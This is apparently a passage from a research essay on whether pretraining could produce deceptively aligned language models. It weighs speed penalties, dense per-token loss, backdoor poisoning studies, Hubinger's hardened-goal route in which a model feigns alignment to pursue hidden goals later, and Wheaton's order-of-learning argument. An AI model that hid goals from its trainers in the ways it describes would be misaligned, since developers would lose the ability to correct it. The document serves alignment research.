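Shavit proposes imposing a preference for fast computation. Developers would train the network with a low limit on computation steps and raise the limit only if the network performed badly. Since a deceptive program also has to do whatever the honest one does, the honest program should be the first to fit within the limit. The argument covers only biases toward certain finished programs, so a deceptive model could still form because of what the network learned early in training. The argument also assumes that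 the network has no memory from one task to the next apart from its weights. With such a memory, the network could work out its deceptive strategy once and reuse it, spreading the extra computation over all its later tasks.

### Whether developers would accept a strong speed penalty

*Deception I ain't got time for that* (2022) likewise explores changing the training process to favor programs that use less computation. Hubinger agrees that deceptive models are at a disadvantage only on speed, but thinks a strong penalty on computation would make models "extremely uncompetitive". Developers build larger networks because extra computation allows a simpler and more general solution.

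Hubinger's evidence is double descent, a common pattern in which a network's error on new examples falls, then rises, then falls again as the network grows. Hubinger uses a translation experiment that varied the size of the network's internal representation. Networks just large enough to fit the training data had the highest error on new text. If the smallest network that fits the data is also the fastest, a pure preference for speed would pick the one that does worst on new text. Hubinger takes this as a sign that real-world data follows simple rules, which are not necessarily quick to compute.

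The experiment is weak evidence about speed because a smaller representation also means fewer weights. The network may have done badly because it had too little room to store a general rule. A better test would hold the number of weights constant and vary how many times the network applies them. Base models also train on so much text that they rarely come close to fitting it perfectly, so the worst point on the curve may not apply to them.

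Shavit thinks that a moderate penalty would do little harm and that developers already impose one. On a fixed budget, a network that does twice as much computation per example can train on only half as many examples, so developers have a reason to limit the size of their networks. But choosing 100 layers instead of 200 doesn't penalize the network for using all 100.

### Longer reasoning that is easier to learn

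In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025), Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues tested whether next-token training favors efficient written reasoning. The task was to find the shortest route through a network of points arranged in columns, where each link leads to the next column and has a length. They trained small transformers from scratch on examples that each contained a network, a written reasoning trace, and the answer.

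The efficient traces averaged 33 steps and found the shortest routes to every point in one column before moving on to the next. The inefficient traces averaged 58 steps. They followed one route to its end, then went back to try others, and revised earlier results when they found a shorter route. All the traces were correct and led to a shortest route.

When both models trained on the same number of tokens, the one that learned from longer traces solved more new problems, although it had seen about a third fewer networks. The gap was wider when both trained on about 200,000 networks. A model trained without written reasoning failed on the larger networks.

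Making the traces longer did not by itself improve accuracy. Alberghi and colleagues wrote every step of the efficient traces twice, which made those traces longer than the inefficient ones, but accuracy fell slightly. Traces that explored the routes in random order averaged 43 steps and gave the worst results of the three methods. The models' next-token confidence was highest in the traces that followed one route at a time, probably because each step built directly on the one before.

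The model trained on random-order traces also drifted toward longer reasoning. When it always wrote its most probable next token, its traces averaged 62 steps, close to the length of the inefficient ones. Choosing tokens with some randomness brought the average back to about 43 and slightly improved accuracy.

These results count against the idea that next-token training generally favors the quickest line of reasoning. Training rewarded predictable steps, and in this task the longer method had the more predictable steps. The models had only three layers and 28.5 million parameters, and the task used an artificial language, so training might favor shorter traces for other kinds of reasoning.

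The study is much weaker evidence about hidden reasoning inside a base model. Every token passed through the same three layers whichever method the model followed, so the longer traces spread the work over more tokens without giving any single prediction more time. The researchers also wrote the traces themselves. A base model that reasoned about paperclips before each prediction would have to do that reasoning between two tokens of someone else's text, where it cannot write out a longer sequence of easy steps.

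## Whether a loss on every token leaves room for other goals

A limit on computation restricts how much a base model can reason before each prediction, but not which goals that reasoning serves. The loss might restrict those goals more directly. In *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, porby (2023) argues that training a model with a loss on every token leaves it little room to acquire goals other than prediction.

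### Feedback on every output

During pretraining, the software compares each output with a known answer as soon as the network produces it. porby treats each comparison as a constraint. If a goal favors a different output at some point in the text, it raises the loss there, and gradient descent pushes against it and helps guide the network toward accurate prediction. Pretraining imposes trillions of these constraints, one for each token, so porby expects far fewer goals to be compatible with it than with training that gives only occasional feedback.

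porby illustrates this with a model that learns to predict both chess and antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. Suppose the network develops a preference for keeping pieces, whatever the game. This helps it predict chess but makes its antichess predictions worse, so every antichess game weakens the preference unless the network learns to apply it only to chess. If the training text also includes recipes, court records and computer logs, hardly any preference about the world would improve predictions everywhere. The preferences that remain should depend on the prompt, as porby's definition of goal agnosticism requires.

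Treating trillions of tokens as independent tests of a model's goals overstates the strength of this argument, because many of the tokens impose the same constraints. A few thousand antichess games might be enough to remove an unconditional preference for keeping pieces, but a goal that doesn't affect antichess predictions will survive those games and the next million too.

### Dense and sparse feedback

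Reinforcement learning often gives much sparser feedback than a loss on every token. For example, a simulated walker might get a reward only when it crosses a distant line. It must first learn to stand, shift its weight and step forward, with no reward for any of these. porby calls a learned tendency to take such intermediate steps "instrumentality", and thinks that sparse rewards encourage it while leaving a wide range of goals open. The walker might learn to value crossing the line, moving fast, or something else that happened to correlate with success.

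The two kinds of feedback also provide very different amounts of information. A pass-or-fail mark on a 1,000-token answer provides at most one bit, and only about 0.08 bits on average if the model passes 1% of the time. *SRPO* (2026), which presents a training method for long reasoning tasks, notes that the one-bit limit holds however long the answer is, while feedback on every token provides more information as the answer gets longer. It reports that methods with feedback on every token match sparse-reward training with 10 to 100 times fewer updates. Those methods train a model on its own answers, so the figures don't apply directly to pretraining.

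A training signal that contains more information doesn't necessarily contain more about a model's goals. Morris and colleagues calculate that if a model gives k answers to a prompt and each is graded pass or fail, the grades contain at most k bits. Those few bits all concern success at the task, whereas most of the information in pretraining text concerns facts, spelling and style, and rules out very little about a model's ultimate aims.

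The important difference is how often feedback arrives, not whether developers call the training prediction or reinforcement learning. In a discussion below the post, porby notes that developers can reward the walker for forward speed as well as for crossing the line, and could also reward it for imitating particular movements. With enough of these rewards, reinforcement learning could produce gradients similar to those of a prediction loss. Conversely, if developers let a predictor write its own text and rewarded it only at the end for the total number of correct predictions, it could benefit from steering toward text that is easy to predict. porby's argument therefore applies to ordinary pretraining in particular, and it gives less reassurance about a model later trained with sparse rewards.

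### How a hostile optimizer could still form

porby also describes how a learned optimizer with a hostile goal might arise inside a predictor:

1. One part of the network receives different training pressure from the network as a whole, more like the sparse feedback of reinforcement learning.
2. This part learns the wrong goal, along with a tendency to take intermediate steps toward it. These steps occur inside the network while it computes a single output.
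3. Gradient descent keeps the part because it does well on the outputs for which the network uses it.
4. As it becomes more capable, it takes over other kinds of prediction by doing well in training, so that the network will also rely on it for unfamiliar prompts.

porby considers this path "hard and unnatural", though perhaps not impossible, because it requires several things to be true at once. The optimizer must outperform every alternative that gradient descent could have found, including optimizers that fit the loss more closely. It needs enough room in the network to learn to plan beyond a single run. It must keep its wrong goal from early in training, yet already be capable enough to realize that it should hide it. And the whole arrangement must be simple enough for gradient descent to come across it by accident.

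The first step is doubtful for a transformer. The walker gets a score and must find out by trial and error which movements produced it, whereas gradient descent calculates how each weight affects the loss on each token. If part of the network compares three plans and passes the best one forward, the gradient normally reaches every stage of that comparison.

Internal feedback can still become sparse. A part that is active only on chess puzzles gets no useful signal until the next puzzle. If the network puts almost all its weight on one plan, the rejected plans barely affect the output, so the gradient contains little information about whether they would have been better. porby also expects more room for other goals in designs with a lot of computation between input and output. In porby's extreme example, a network containing a whole simulated world would have room for all sorts of goals, much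 more than a standard transformer has.

### Why each step toward a hidden goal matters

Even if a finished deceptive model would have a low loss, training has to build it through many small changes. porby points out that the steps toward a hostile optimizer must themselves serve the training objective. A goal that affects predictions before the model can hide it will usually raise the loss, and training will weaken it. If the goal has no effect on predictions, it produces no gradient that would strengthen it.

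This is a good argument against a goal that develops separately from the rest of the network, but it is weaker against a goal that comes with something useful. Suppose a planning process lowers the loss by 0.1 nats on each of 1,000 tokens but, because of a stray preference, raises it by 1 nat on each of ten others. (A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The process lowers the total loss by 90 nats, so training would keep it. Further training should remove the preference if a small change to the weights can do so without damaging the planning. Otherwise, the preference can remain for a long time.

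The last step toward deception could also be small if a base model can reuse the mechanisms it needs to predict text written by people who deceive. But the loss doesn't reward that step, so it would need some other cause, such as a side effect of learning something else.

### How much accuracy a goal can cost

Adding 1 nat to the loss on a token means dividing the probability of the correct answer by about 2.7, for example from 50% to 18%. Suppose a goal does this to one token in a million. It raises the average loss by only 10⁻⁶ nats. But over a training text of 10¹³ tokens, it affects 10 million of them, so the total cost is 10⁷ nats. Here is how that compares with a goal that interferes less often:

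| How often the goal costs 1 nat | Rise in average loss | Total over 10¹³ tokens | Effect on the goal's odds under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token in a million | 10⁻⁶ nats | 10⁷ nats | Divided by about 10^4,300,000 |
| One token in a trillion | 10⁻¹² nats | 10 nats | Divided by about 22,000 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | No change |

The last column compares a model that has the goal with an otherwise identical model that doesn't. An ideal Bayesian would reject the first goal completely, because it adds about 14 million bits of loss, while Carlsmith estimated that a schemer could save about 50 bits by having a simpler goal. The second goal adds about 14 bits, so a modest advantage in simplicity could make up for it. The third adds none, so only inductive bias can count against it.

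Gradient descent takes noisy steps, so even the first goal's effect on the loss might barely influence it. Suppose each batch contains 4 million tokens, and the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats. The first goal would affect about four tokens per batch. Chance alone would make the average loss vary by about 0.0015 nats from batch to batch, which is 1,500 times the goal's effect and would hide it in a chart of the training loss.

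But gradient descent can weaken the goal even if the goal barely changes the average loss. The gradient from each affected token moves the weights in a direction that reduces the error on that token. If the 10 million errors have a common cause, these contributions can add up while much of the noise cancels, but they may cancel too if the goal causes a different kind of error each time.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) provides some evidence that training can respond to such rare signals. The researchers added malicious documents to the pretraining text of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The documents taught the models a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears when a prompt contains a trigger, which in this case was producing useless output. In the largest model, 250 documents reliably created the backdoor, though they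 made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same number worked in the smaller models, where it was a larger share of the training text. The researchers saw no successful attack with 100 documents.

So an error on one token in a million isn't necessarily too rare for gradient descent to correct. However, the poisoned documents all trained the same behavior, which made it unusually easy to learn. A goal that interferes with one token in a trillion would cause only ten errors in the whole run, and training might never correct it.

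### The same outputs for different reasons

The loss depends only on the probabilities a network gives, so two networks that give the same probabilities for different reasons get the same loss. This is a serious gap in the dense-loss argument, although identical outputs do restrict a network's internals somewhat. Suppose the last-layer vectors of two language models have the same number of dimensions, and the models give exactly the same probabilities for every input. If one model's vectors use all the available dimensions, the two sets of vectors must be the same up to an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch.

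The guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation brings their last-layer vectors close together. In their construction, both models assign almost all the probability to the same token but organize the very unlikely tokens differently, which hardly affects the loss because those tokens almost never occur.

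*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison, based on logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. If two models' logits are close enough, their last-layer vectors must be similar. But pretraining minimizes a loss based on probabilities, and a small divergence between two models' probabilities only weakly guarantees that their logits are close. If the smallest probability either model gives to any token is 1 in 100,000, the bound on the squared distance between the logits is about 53 million times the divergence.

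These results cover only the last layer. Two networks could produce the same last-layer vectors through completely different computations, and only one of those computations might involve a long-term goal. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that a single network can also contain several separate mechanisms for the same function, when ideally one shared mechanism would be enough.

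Different reasons become dangerous if they lead to different behavior on new prompts, and porby accepts that the loss restricts behavior much less there. Porby still expects a predictor with little instrumentality to fail mostly by producing nonsense rather than by competently pursuing the wrong goal, but says this needs testing.

Nonsense output is most plausible for prompts very far from the training text. But language models can combine familiar skills in new ways, so a prompt may be unlike any training document and still be well within a model's abilities. Training gives no direct feedback on how the model uses its abilities on such prompts, so the dense-loss argument then depends on an inductive bias toward continuing to predict in the same way.

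### How later tokens shape earlier computation

A loss on every token might seem to make a network care only about the next one. But in a transformer, the computation at one position can also affect the predictions at later positions, through attention, the mechanism by which each position reads information from earlier ones. Gradients flow back along the same connections. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the total gradient as

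∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ, over all positions i and all j ≥ i

Here ℓⱼ is the loss on the prediction made at position j, and θᵢ is the copy of the weights used at position i. The copies are identical in a real transformer, but separating them shows where each part of the gradient comes from. The terms with j = i train the computation at position i to improve the prediction there, while the terms with j > i train it to be more useful for later predictions.

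A network that has processed "The Eiffel Tower" can recall the tower's location even if the next word is almost certainly "is". The location is of little use for predicting "is", but it helps predict words that come soon after. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* cites evidence that language models recall facts early in this way.

Wu and colleagues measured how much such preparation matters by training networks in which the loss at one position could not change the internal results passed on from earlier positions. They first used an artificial task in which the correct answer was sometimes the current number and sometimes a sum calculated from the previous ten. The best strategy was to prepare each number's contribution to later sums in advance, though this didn't help with the current answer. In one version, the ordinary network had an error of 0.003 and the restricted one 1.03, compared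 with 1.26 for a network that always answered zero.

The effect was much smaller for real text. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with the restriction. A version that could not use any information from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier computation therefore came from features that were already useful for the current prediction. In tests of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, computation done specifically for later predictions mattered more in larger models.

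Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger effect in tiny models trained on children's stories, where blocking these gradients raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. They also stopped later losses from training the weights that extract information from earlier positions, which Wu and colleagues had allowed. This stricter restriction may explain part of the difference.

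Rofin and colleagues identified another way for a network to learn features that don't help with the next token. Because a transformer shares its weights across positions, a feature it learns at positions where it is useful can also appear at positions where it isn't. They studied a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal. The loss on the next move did not measurably push the network to represent those squares, but it represented them anyway, though less accurately than the squares that mattered. It learned to do this because of the loss on later moves and the shared weights.

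These findings rule out the simplest version of the dense-loss argument, in which everything a network computes must help predict the next token. They are much weaker evidence that a network will learn an objective about outcomes in the world, because the whole gradient still comes from prediction losses on tokens in the training text, not from what happens in the world after training.

Training also doesn't reward the network for distorting its current answer to help with later tokens. A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* imagines a model that must predict two consecutive Fibonacci numbers, with one part predicting the first and a weaker part predicting the second. During training, the second part reads the correct first number from the training text, not the model's answer. Hiding a clue in the first answer, such as writing 55.0000000000034 instead of 55 (34 is the previous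 Fibonacci number), would therefore raise the loss on the first number without lowering it on the second.

### What the indistinguishability theorem guarantees

A goal could also affect text so gradually that no single token looks wrong. Suppose a document contains 100 choices between a favorable and an unfavorable word, and real text uses each word half the time. A model that gives the favorable word a 51% probability makes only a tiny error on each choice. But it will write more than 50 favorable words in about 54% of documents, compared with 46% for real text. A test that counts words could detect the difference.

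*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* proves that minimizing the next-token loss can eliminate such differences. The theorem concerns tests that take an opening from a real document and the next k tokens, then output yes or no. A test might check whether the grammar is correct, or whether each step of a calculation follows from the last. A test's "advantage" is the difference between how often it outputs yes for the model's continuations and for real ones, averaged over openings. The word-counting test has an advantage of about 0.08.

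The theorem applies to recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. We can set any limits on the advantage, on k, and on the test's size and running time. Minimizing the loss at a suitable network size then gives a model whose output no test within those limits can distinguish from the training text with more than the allowed advantage. The required network size grows only polynomially with k and the size of the tests, and it doesn't depend on document length.

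The proof shows how to turn any successful test into a better model:

1. Suppose a test has an advantage of α, so the model writes continuations that get a "yes" too often.
2. Multiply the probability of each such continuation by e^(−α), then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This lowers the loss by at least α²/4k nats per token.
3. A slightly larger recurrent network can carry out this correction. So if the best slightly larger network has almost the same loss as the current one, no such test can exist.

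The loss can't keep falling by this amount forever, so only a limited number of network sizes can fail the last condition. Choosing a size at random from a large enough range works with at least 90% probability. Nobody has to know what the tests are, because minimizing the loss already accounts for all of them.

This strengthens porby's case about outputs. Training scores one token at a time, but a model that minimizes the loss must also get patterns across many tokens right. However, the loss must be minimized very precisely. For a test with an advantage of 0.05 on 100-token continuations, the guaranteed improvement is only about six millionths of a nat per token. That is close to the loss added by the goal that interfered with one token in a million, so noise in training could hide it too.

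The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for a given network size, which gradient descent may not do. It also lets the network's computation grow exponentially with k, because the correction in the proof depends on every possible continuation. A transformer with a fixed number of layers couldn't do that much computation for long passages.

The guarantee can also miss rare behavior, because the advantage is an average over openings from the training distribution. If a model behaves differently after only one opening in 1,000, the difference adds at most 0.001 to any test's advantage. A difference that appears only after openings that never occur in that distribution adds nothing.

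The theorem also doesn't determine the network's internal objective, because the tests use only text. No test, however large, can distinguish two models that give the same probabilities for different reasons.

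## The order in which pretraining teaches skills and when objectives become fixed

Two objectives that lead to the same predictions have the same loss. The loss therefore can't determine which one a network learns, but the path that training takes might. A network acquires its abilities gradually, and an objective that forms early could influence everything that forms later. If this path dependence is strong, the network's final objective depends less on how simple and fast the finished model is than on what the network learned first and whether later training could still change it.

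### From proxies to hardened goals

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger judges each route through training by how much each change improves performance and how many changes must happen in sequence. The first matters because gradient descent makes the changes that help most right away, and the second because a longer route has more places to go wrong.

Every route in the talk starts with proxies, such as the habit of running right in the video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge. A model picks up many rough rules of this kind early on, along with some knowledge of the world. Hubinger assumes that training then becomes varied enough to expose every flaw in the rules, so a successful model must eventually understand exactly what training rewards. The Christ, the Luther and the Pascal each get there differently:

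- **Perfected proxies (Christ).** Gradient descent corrects the proxies until they match the training goal, before the model learns that it is in training.
- **A pointer (Luther).** The model learns what training rewards while its proxies are still flawed. Gradient descent replaces the proxies with a pointer to this knowledge.
- **Hardened goals (Pascal).** The model again learns what training rewards while its proxies are flawed, but gradient descent turns the proxies into long-term goals. The model then does what training rewards so that it can pursue those goals later.

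Hubinger thinks perfected proxies are unlikely if the training goal is complicated. Correcting the proxies and adding to the world model both have diminishing returns, so gradient descent should improve the two together. Hubinger adds that developers use far more computation for pretraining, which mostly teaches a model about the world, than for fine-tuning, which mostly improves its proxies. That is weak support, because developers, not gradient descent, decide how to divide the computation between these stages.

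At some point in training, the model should therefore contain more information about the training goal than its proxies reflect. Hubinger calls this gap an "overhang". For example, an agent might find coins with a crude detector that also responds to yellow buttons, while another part of its network contains enough information to tell the two apart. Connecting that information to the agent's actions would immediately improve its performance.

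A pointer can close the gap gradually, as a new circuit that draws on the world model begins to influence the agent's actions, outperforms the old detector, and eventually replaces it. But many possible pointers are slightly wrong. For example, "do what the person in that chair says" and "do what Bob, the head of the company, says" lead to the same behavior until somebody else sits in the chair. Each such mistake makes performance worse until training corrects it.

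A long-term goal closes the gap without a pointer. If an agent wants yellow buttons forever and understands how training works, it has a reason to use everything it knows about what training rewards. An agent that wants stamps forever would behave identically in training, so the loss produces no gradient that could correct either goal. Hubinger describes such proxies as "crystallized". Only regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, could still change them.

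Hubinger considered this the easiest of the three routes to a complicated training goal. The whole account assumes high path dependence, though, and Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence. The talk included evidence for both. When researchers repeatedly fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on the same data, some of the resulting models generalized very differently from others. But some networks that learn arithmetic generalize badly for a long time and then settle on the exact method, apparently regardless of what they did before.

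### Why prediction could be learned in time

Pure prediction may be an exception because it should be a much easier goal to perfect. Gradient descent might give the model this goal well before the model understands that it is in training. Becoming deceptive afterward would not improve the model's predictions, so training would not favor changing the goal.

Hubinger and colleagues state that proxies lag behind the world model only if the training goal is complicated. If prediction is as simple as they think, there is hardly any gap in which a long-term goal could take hold.

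The early behavior of a base model also fits this view. A network that has learned only word frequencies gives "the" a fairly high probability almost everywhere. We could say that it has a proxy aim of writing common words, or that it is a predictor that doesn't know much yet. The second description fits what happens next, because the network stops favoring "the" wherever it learns that another word is more likely.

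The exemption is weaker if "prediction" covers several objectives, such as predicting a source that ends in 2022 and predicting one with no end date. Even if training produces one of these very early, the loss never pushes the model toward the other. Simplicity could therefore make a prediction objective form early enough, but it might not be the one developers want.

Later training may also remove the exemption. Hubinger gives the example of fine-tuning a model to maximize human approval, a more complicated goal that could create a new overhang. By then the model may know much more about how developers train it, so it matters when it learns this.

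### How much situational awareness helps with prediction

Hubinger and colleagues describe situational awareness as "only minimally relevant" to performance in pretraining. If so, a base model could train for a long time without being able to deceive anyone about its goals. But they also list several ways the awareness could lower the loss, once gradient descent has fewer easier improvements to make:

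- It could help the model work out how developers selected the training text.
- The model could examine its own workings to predict what other AI systems will write, or what a machine learning paper will report.
- Knowing how AI systems work could help it predict what AI companies will do.
- If its own output appeared in the training text, recognizing it would make that text easier to predict.

Besides making the point about stricter data filtering, Jacob Pfau objected that this low estimate seemed to clash with the worry about anthropic capture. A model that reasons about whether its data comes from a simulation is already reasoning about its own situation. The two positions are compatible if such reasoning appears only late in training, but then the period without situational awareness offers only temporary protection.

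Much of the disagreement comes from confusing knowledge about training with situational awareness. Hubinger noted in 2022 that language models already knew many facts about machine learning, because they had to predict papers on the subject, but didn't seem to understand that they were being trained themselves. A model can learn from the text alone that duplicate documents are rare, without knowing that a developer's filter removed them. It can also predict what a person who fully understands the model's situation would write, without applying that understanding to itself.

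Introspection requires the model to apply facts about language models to itself, but it would help predict few tokens. Suppose, using invented figures, that one token in a thousand comes from text about the behavior of language models, and that introspection reduces the loss by 0.1 bits on 1% of those tokens. The average reduction is a millionth of a bit per token. Grammar and geography would reduce the loss far more, so gradient descent should learn them first. But over 10 trillion tokens the reduction from introspection adds up to 10 million bits, so the model could still learn it in a long enough run. The reduction would be larger if language models wrote more of the training text.

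### Wheaton's argument from the order of learning

In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton (2023) argues that the order in which a model is likely to learn things makes deceptive alignment less likely. A deceptively aligned model needs four things: goals about the outside world, goals that extend far into the future, an understanding of what training rewards, and situational awareness. Wheaton thinks long-term goals and situational awareness are both very unlikely to arise in pretraining.

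One reason is that gradient descent responds only to the effects of small changes. Let s be the model's situational awareness and g the reach of its goals into the future, and suppose that deception lowers the loss by s times g:

loss = baseline − s · g

The loss changes at a rate of −g as s increases, and at a rate of −s as g increases, so each property lowers the loss only if the model already has the other. If both start at zero, both rates are zero, and the gradient doesn't increase either one.

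This formula is only an illustration, but it also shows how the argument could fail. If introspection or something else raises s to 0.1, longer-term goals begin to lower the loss. Wheaton answers that small increases in g would still bring no benefit. Deception is worthwhile only if the model cares more about what it could do after escaping oversight than about what it gives up until then. It would have to wait through the rest of pretraining and probably much of fine-tuning. Extending a model's goals from 10 tokens ahead to 11 would not let it benefit from deception. The model may even predict the current token worse, because the added concern competes with that prediction.

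This is a good reply to Hubinger's claim that turning proxies into long-term goals is a short and simple change. It is less convincing if a goal's time horizon can lengthen suddenly. Hubinger and colleagues point out that gradient descent might repurpose the planning machinery that a base model uses to predict people. The model would then not need to extend its horizon one token at a time. But the loss would reward the switch only after it was complete enough to work, so something else would have to cause the first part of it.

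Wheaton expects the order to be favorable in fine-tuning as well. Suppose developers want a model that follows instructions within ethical limits. Pretraining has already taught the model much about instructions and ethics, but it has no long-term goals yet. Fine-tuning only has to make it pursue concepts it already has. Its idea of ethics may be flawed, but the model both aims at that idea and treats it as its best guess about what training rewards. It therefore has no reason to hide its goal, and correcting the idea also corrects the goal.

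A model that wanted paperclips before it understood the training goal would have separate concepts for the two goals, so it could pursue the training goal as a means to getting paperclips. Further training would then improve its understanding of what developers want without changing what it wants. The danger is therefore that a model acquires a lasting goal before it understands the training goal. Wheaton thinks extensive pretraining makes this order unlikely.

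### Objections to Wheaton's argument

*Pre-Training + Fine-Tuning Favors Deception* starts from the same fact, that a pretrained model already understands a great deal, but draws the opposite conclusion. If developers train a model on prediction and then on human approval, the model already understands approval when fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning may therefore connect this understanding to the model's outputs without making approval part of its objective. Making approval part of the objective would require redirecting the model from the old training goal to the new one.

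But that connection is deceptive only if the model has an objective that winning approval would serve. If it aims only to predict the current token, approval doesn't help it. The argument applies best to a model that finished pretraining with a goal about the future, and Wheaton doubts that any would.

One commenter on Wheaton's essay thought that a deceptive fine-tuned model had most likely become deceptive during pretraining. "Predict tokens well" and "predict the fine-tuning tokens well" are very similar aims, so a model with the first should move quickly to the second, whereas acquiring a hidden motive during fine-tuning would take a much larger change. The commenter suggested that a long-term goal could arise in pretraining because it would lead the model to predict well as a form of deception. Wheaton replied with the argument about small steps. The commenter thought the change needed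 for deception was about equally large in both stages, which makes it hard to treat either as safe.

Another commenter asked whether Wheaton's argument proves too much, since evolution selected people for what happened to their genes over the next few generations, yet some people care about what happens billions of years from now. Wheaton answered that a gene's effects continue indefinitely, and that evolution tries random variations whereas gradient descent follows a local slope. The example shows that a process can produce long-term goals without being designed to. But people acquired those goals in a world where planning ahead was useful, whereas a base model's predictions during pretraining don't affect the text it sees next.

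A third objection was that a base model may already contain every part of a deceptive strategy, because it has to predict text written by people who have long-term plans, know what situation they are in, and sometimes pretend to agree with whoever has power over them. Fine-tuning would then only have to assemble the parts. Wheaton replied to a similar point that a model can understand a way of thinking without adopting it, as people do when they understand a moral theory they reject. This is plausible for a base model, but less reassuring once developers train the model to play one character consistently, because they may also strengthen whatever motives the model attributes to that character.

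Wheaton's estimate of less than 1% applies to "transformative" AI that developers train in stages, including human feedback on many tasks, not to base models. It depends on several judgments about the order in which things form during training, and the essay has no measurements for most of them. The argument about pretraining is stronger than the one about fine-tuning, because pretraining computes a loss on every token, so a flawed goal has more chances to appear in the loss.

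### What language models learn first

Chang and Bergen reported in 2022 that language models rely mostly on how common each token is early in training, and only gradually take the context into account. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen found in 2025 that models learn the statistics of short runs of tokens before those of longer ones. After "sheep farmers in New", a model that uses only the frequencies of single tokens might predict "the", one that uses the frequencies of pairs might predict "York", and one that uses the longer context might predict "Zealand".

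Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, studied whether models also acquire more complex skills in a fixed order. They used models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, whose developers had released checkpoints, or copies saved during pretraining. They tested about 20 checkpoints per model, covering at most the first trillion tokens of training.

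The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. A simple task might be to turn "run" into "running" or to put a word in capitals, and the composite of those two is to turn "run" into "RUNNING". For each model and task, they recorded the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed 80%.

Every model learned early to copy and, in easy cases, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The models next learned to switch between capital and small letters, then to change word forms, then to translate and do other tasks that need knowledge. They learned harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks last, if at all. For each of 45 pairs of models, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learned the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, even though the model families had trained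 on different data.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved picking out a word's first letter. These exceptions suggest that a skill people see as a prerequisite may not be one for a network.

The agreement also depends on how one defines learning a task. When Liu and colleagues used a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy, the correlations fell substantially. A model whose best accuracy on a task is 10% reaches nine-tenths of its best at 9%, which may happen early and mean very little. The researchers suggest that a fixed threshold marks when the network can do the computation.

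They could also use the model's internal activity to predict when a skill would develop. For each task, they averaged the activity over prompts the model answered correctly, then compared these averages across tasks. Tasks with similar activity tended to have similar learning curves. They used only these similarities to predict the whole learning curves of composite tasks they had left out, and the predictions accounted for about 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model.

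This supports one part of Hubinger's account. Situational awareness probably requires both factual knowledge and some reasoning, which came later than copying and simple changes to words, so it should come late too. That is an inference, because none of the 91 tasks tested whether a model knew that it was a model. The tasks didn't measure objectives either. A network could learn to translate at the same point in training whether it aimed at accurate prediction or at plausible text.

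### How much the random seed matters

If small accidents early in training determined a model's objective, runs that differ only in their random seed should sometimes end up with different objectives. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides runs that can be used to look for such differences. It covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each size, including one that already existed. Every run used the same 300-billion-token collection of text. The seed changed the starting weights and how the software shuffled and packed the documents.

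Most runs went through the same phases at about the same time. Answers to multiple-choice questions stopped looking random after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. Information about grammar and meaning built up in the networks' internal representations between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell at every model size except the largest, and fell most in the smallest models.

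The runs agreed much less about individual answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between runs of the same size peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled near 0.5. If each question has four answers and a model picks each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer about 62% of the time. The researchers suspect the early peak occurred because all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers, so it probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

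Answers also kept changing within a run. A model's agreement with its own final answers stayed at about 0.5 between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and rose only later. This is evidence against behavior in general becoming fixed early, but an objective could still form early while knowledge continues to change.

Two of the ten models with 410 million parameters, the largest size, had loss spikes during training and finished with lower accuracy than the others. Statistics of their weights, such as overall size and spread, departed from the normal pattern long before their accuracy fell. This looks like path dependence, since all ten models had the same design and trained on the same documents. But when van der Wal and colleagues used these statistics to predict final accuracy from partial runs, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to do so reliably. Either the outcome was not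 settled until late in training, or the statistics were too crude to predict it earlier.

These differences do not mean that the ten models have different objectives. Two small models may disagree about a science question because neither knows the answer, and they may represent the same facts differently, as Yang and Park's city models did.

### Goals that persist in maze agents

Reinforcement learning offers clearer evidence that early goals can last. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small agents to find an object in a maze. The objects came in 12 combinations of three colors and four shapes. Some agents trained on only one object. Others trained on one object for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more.

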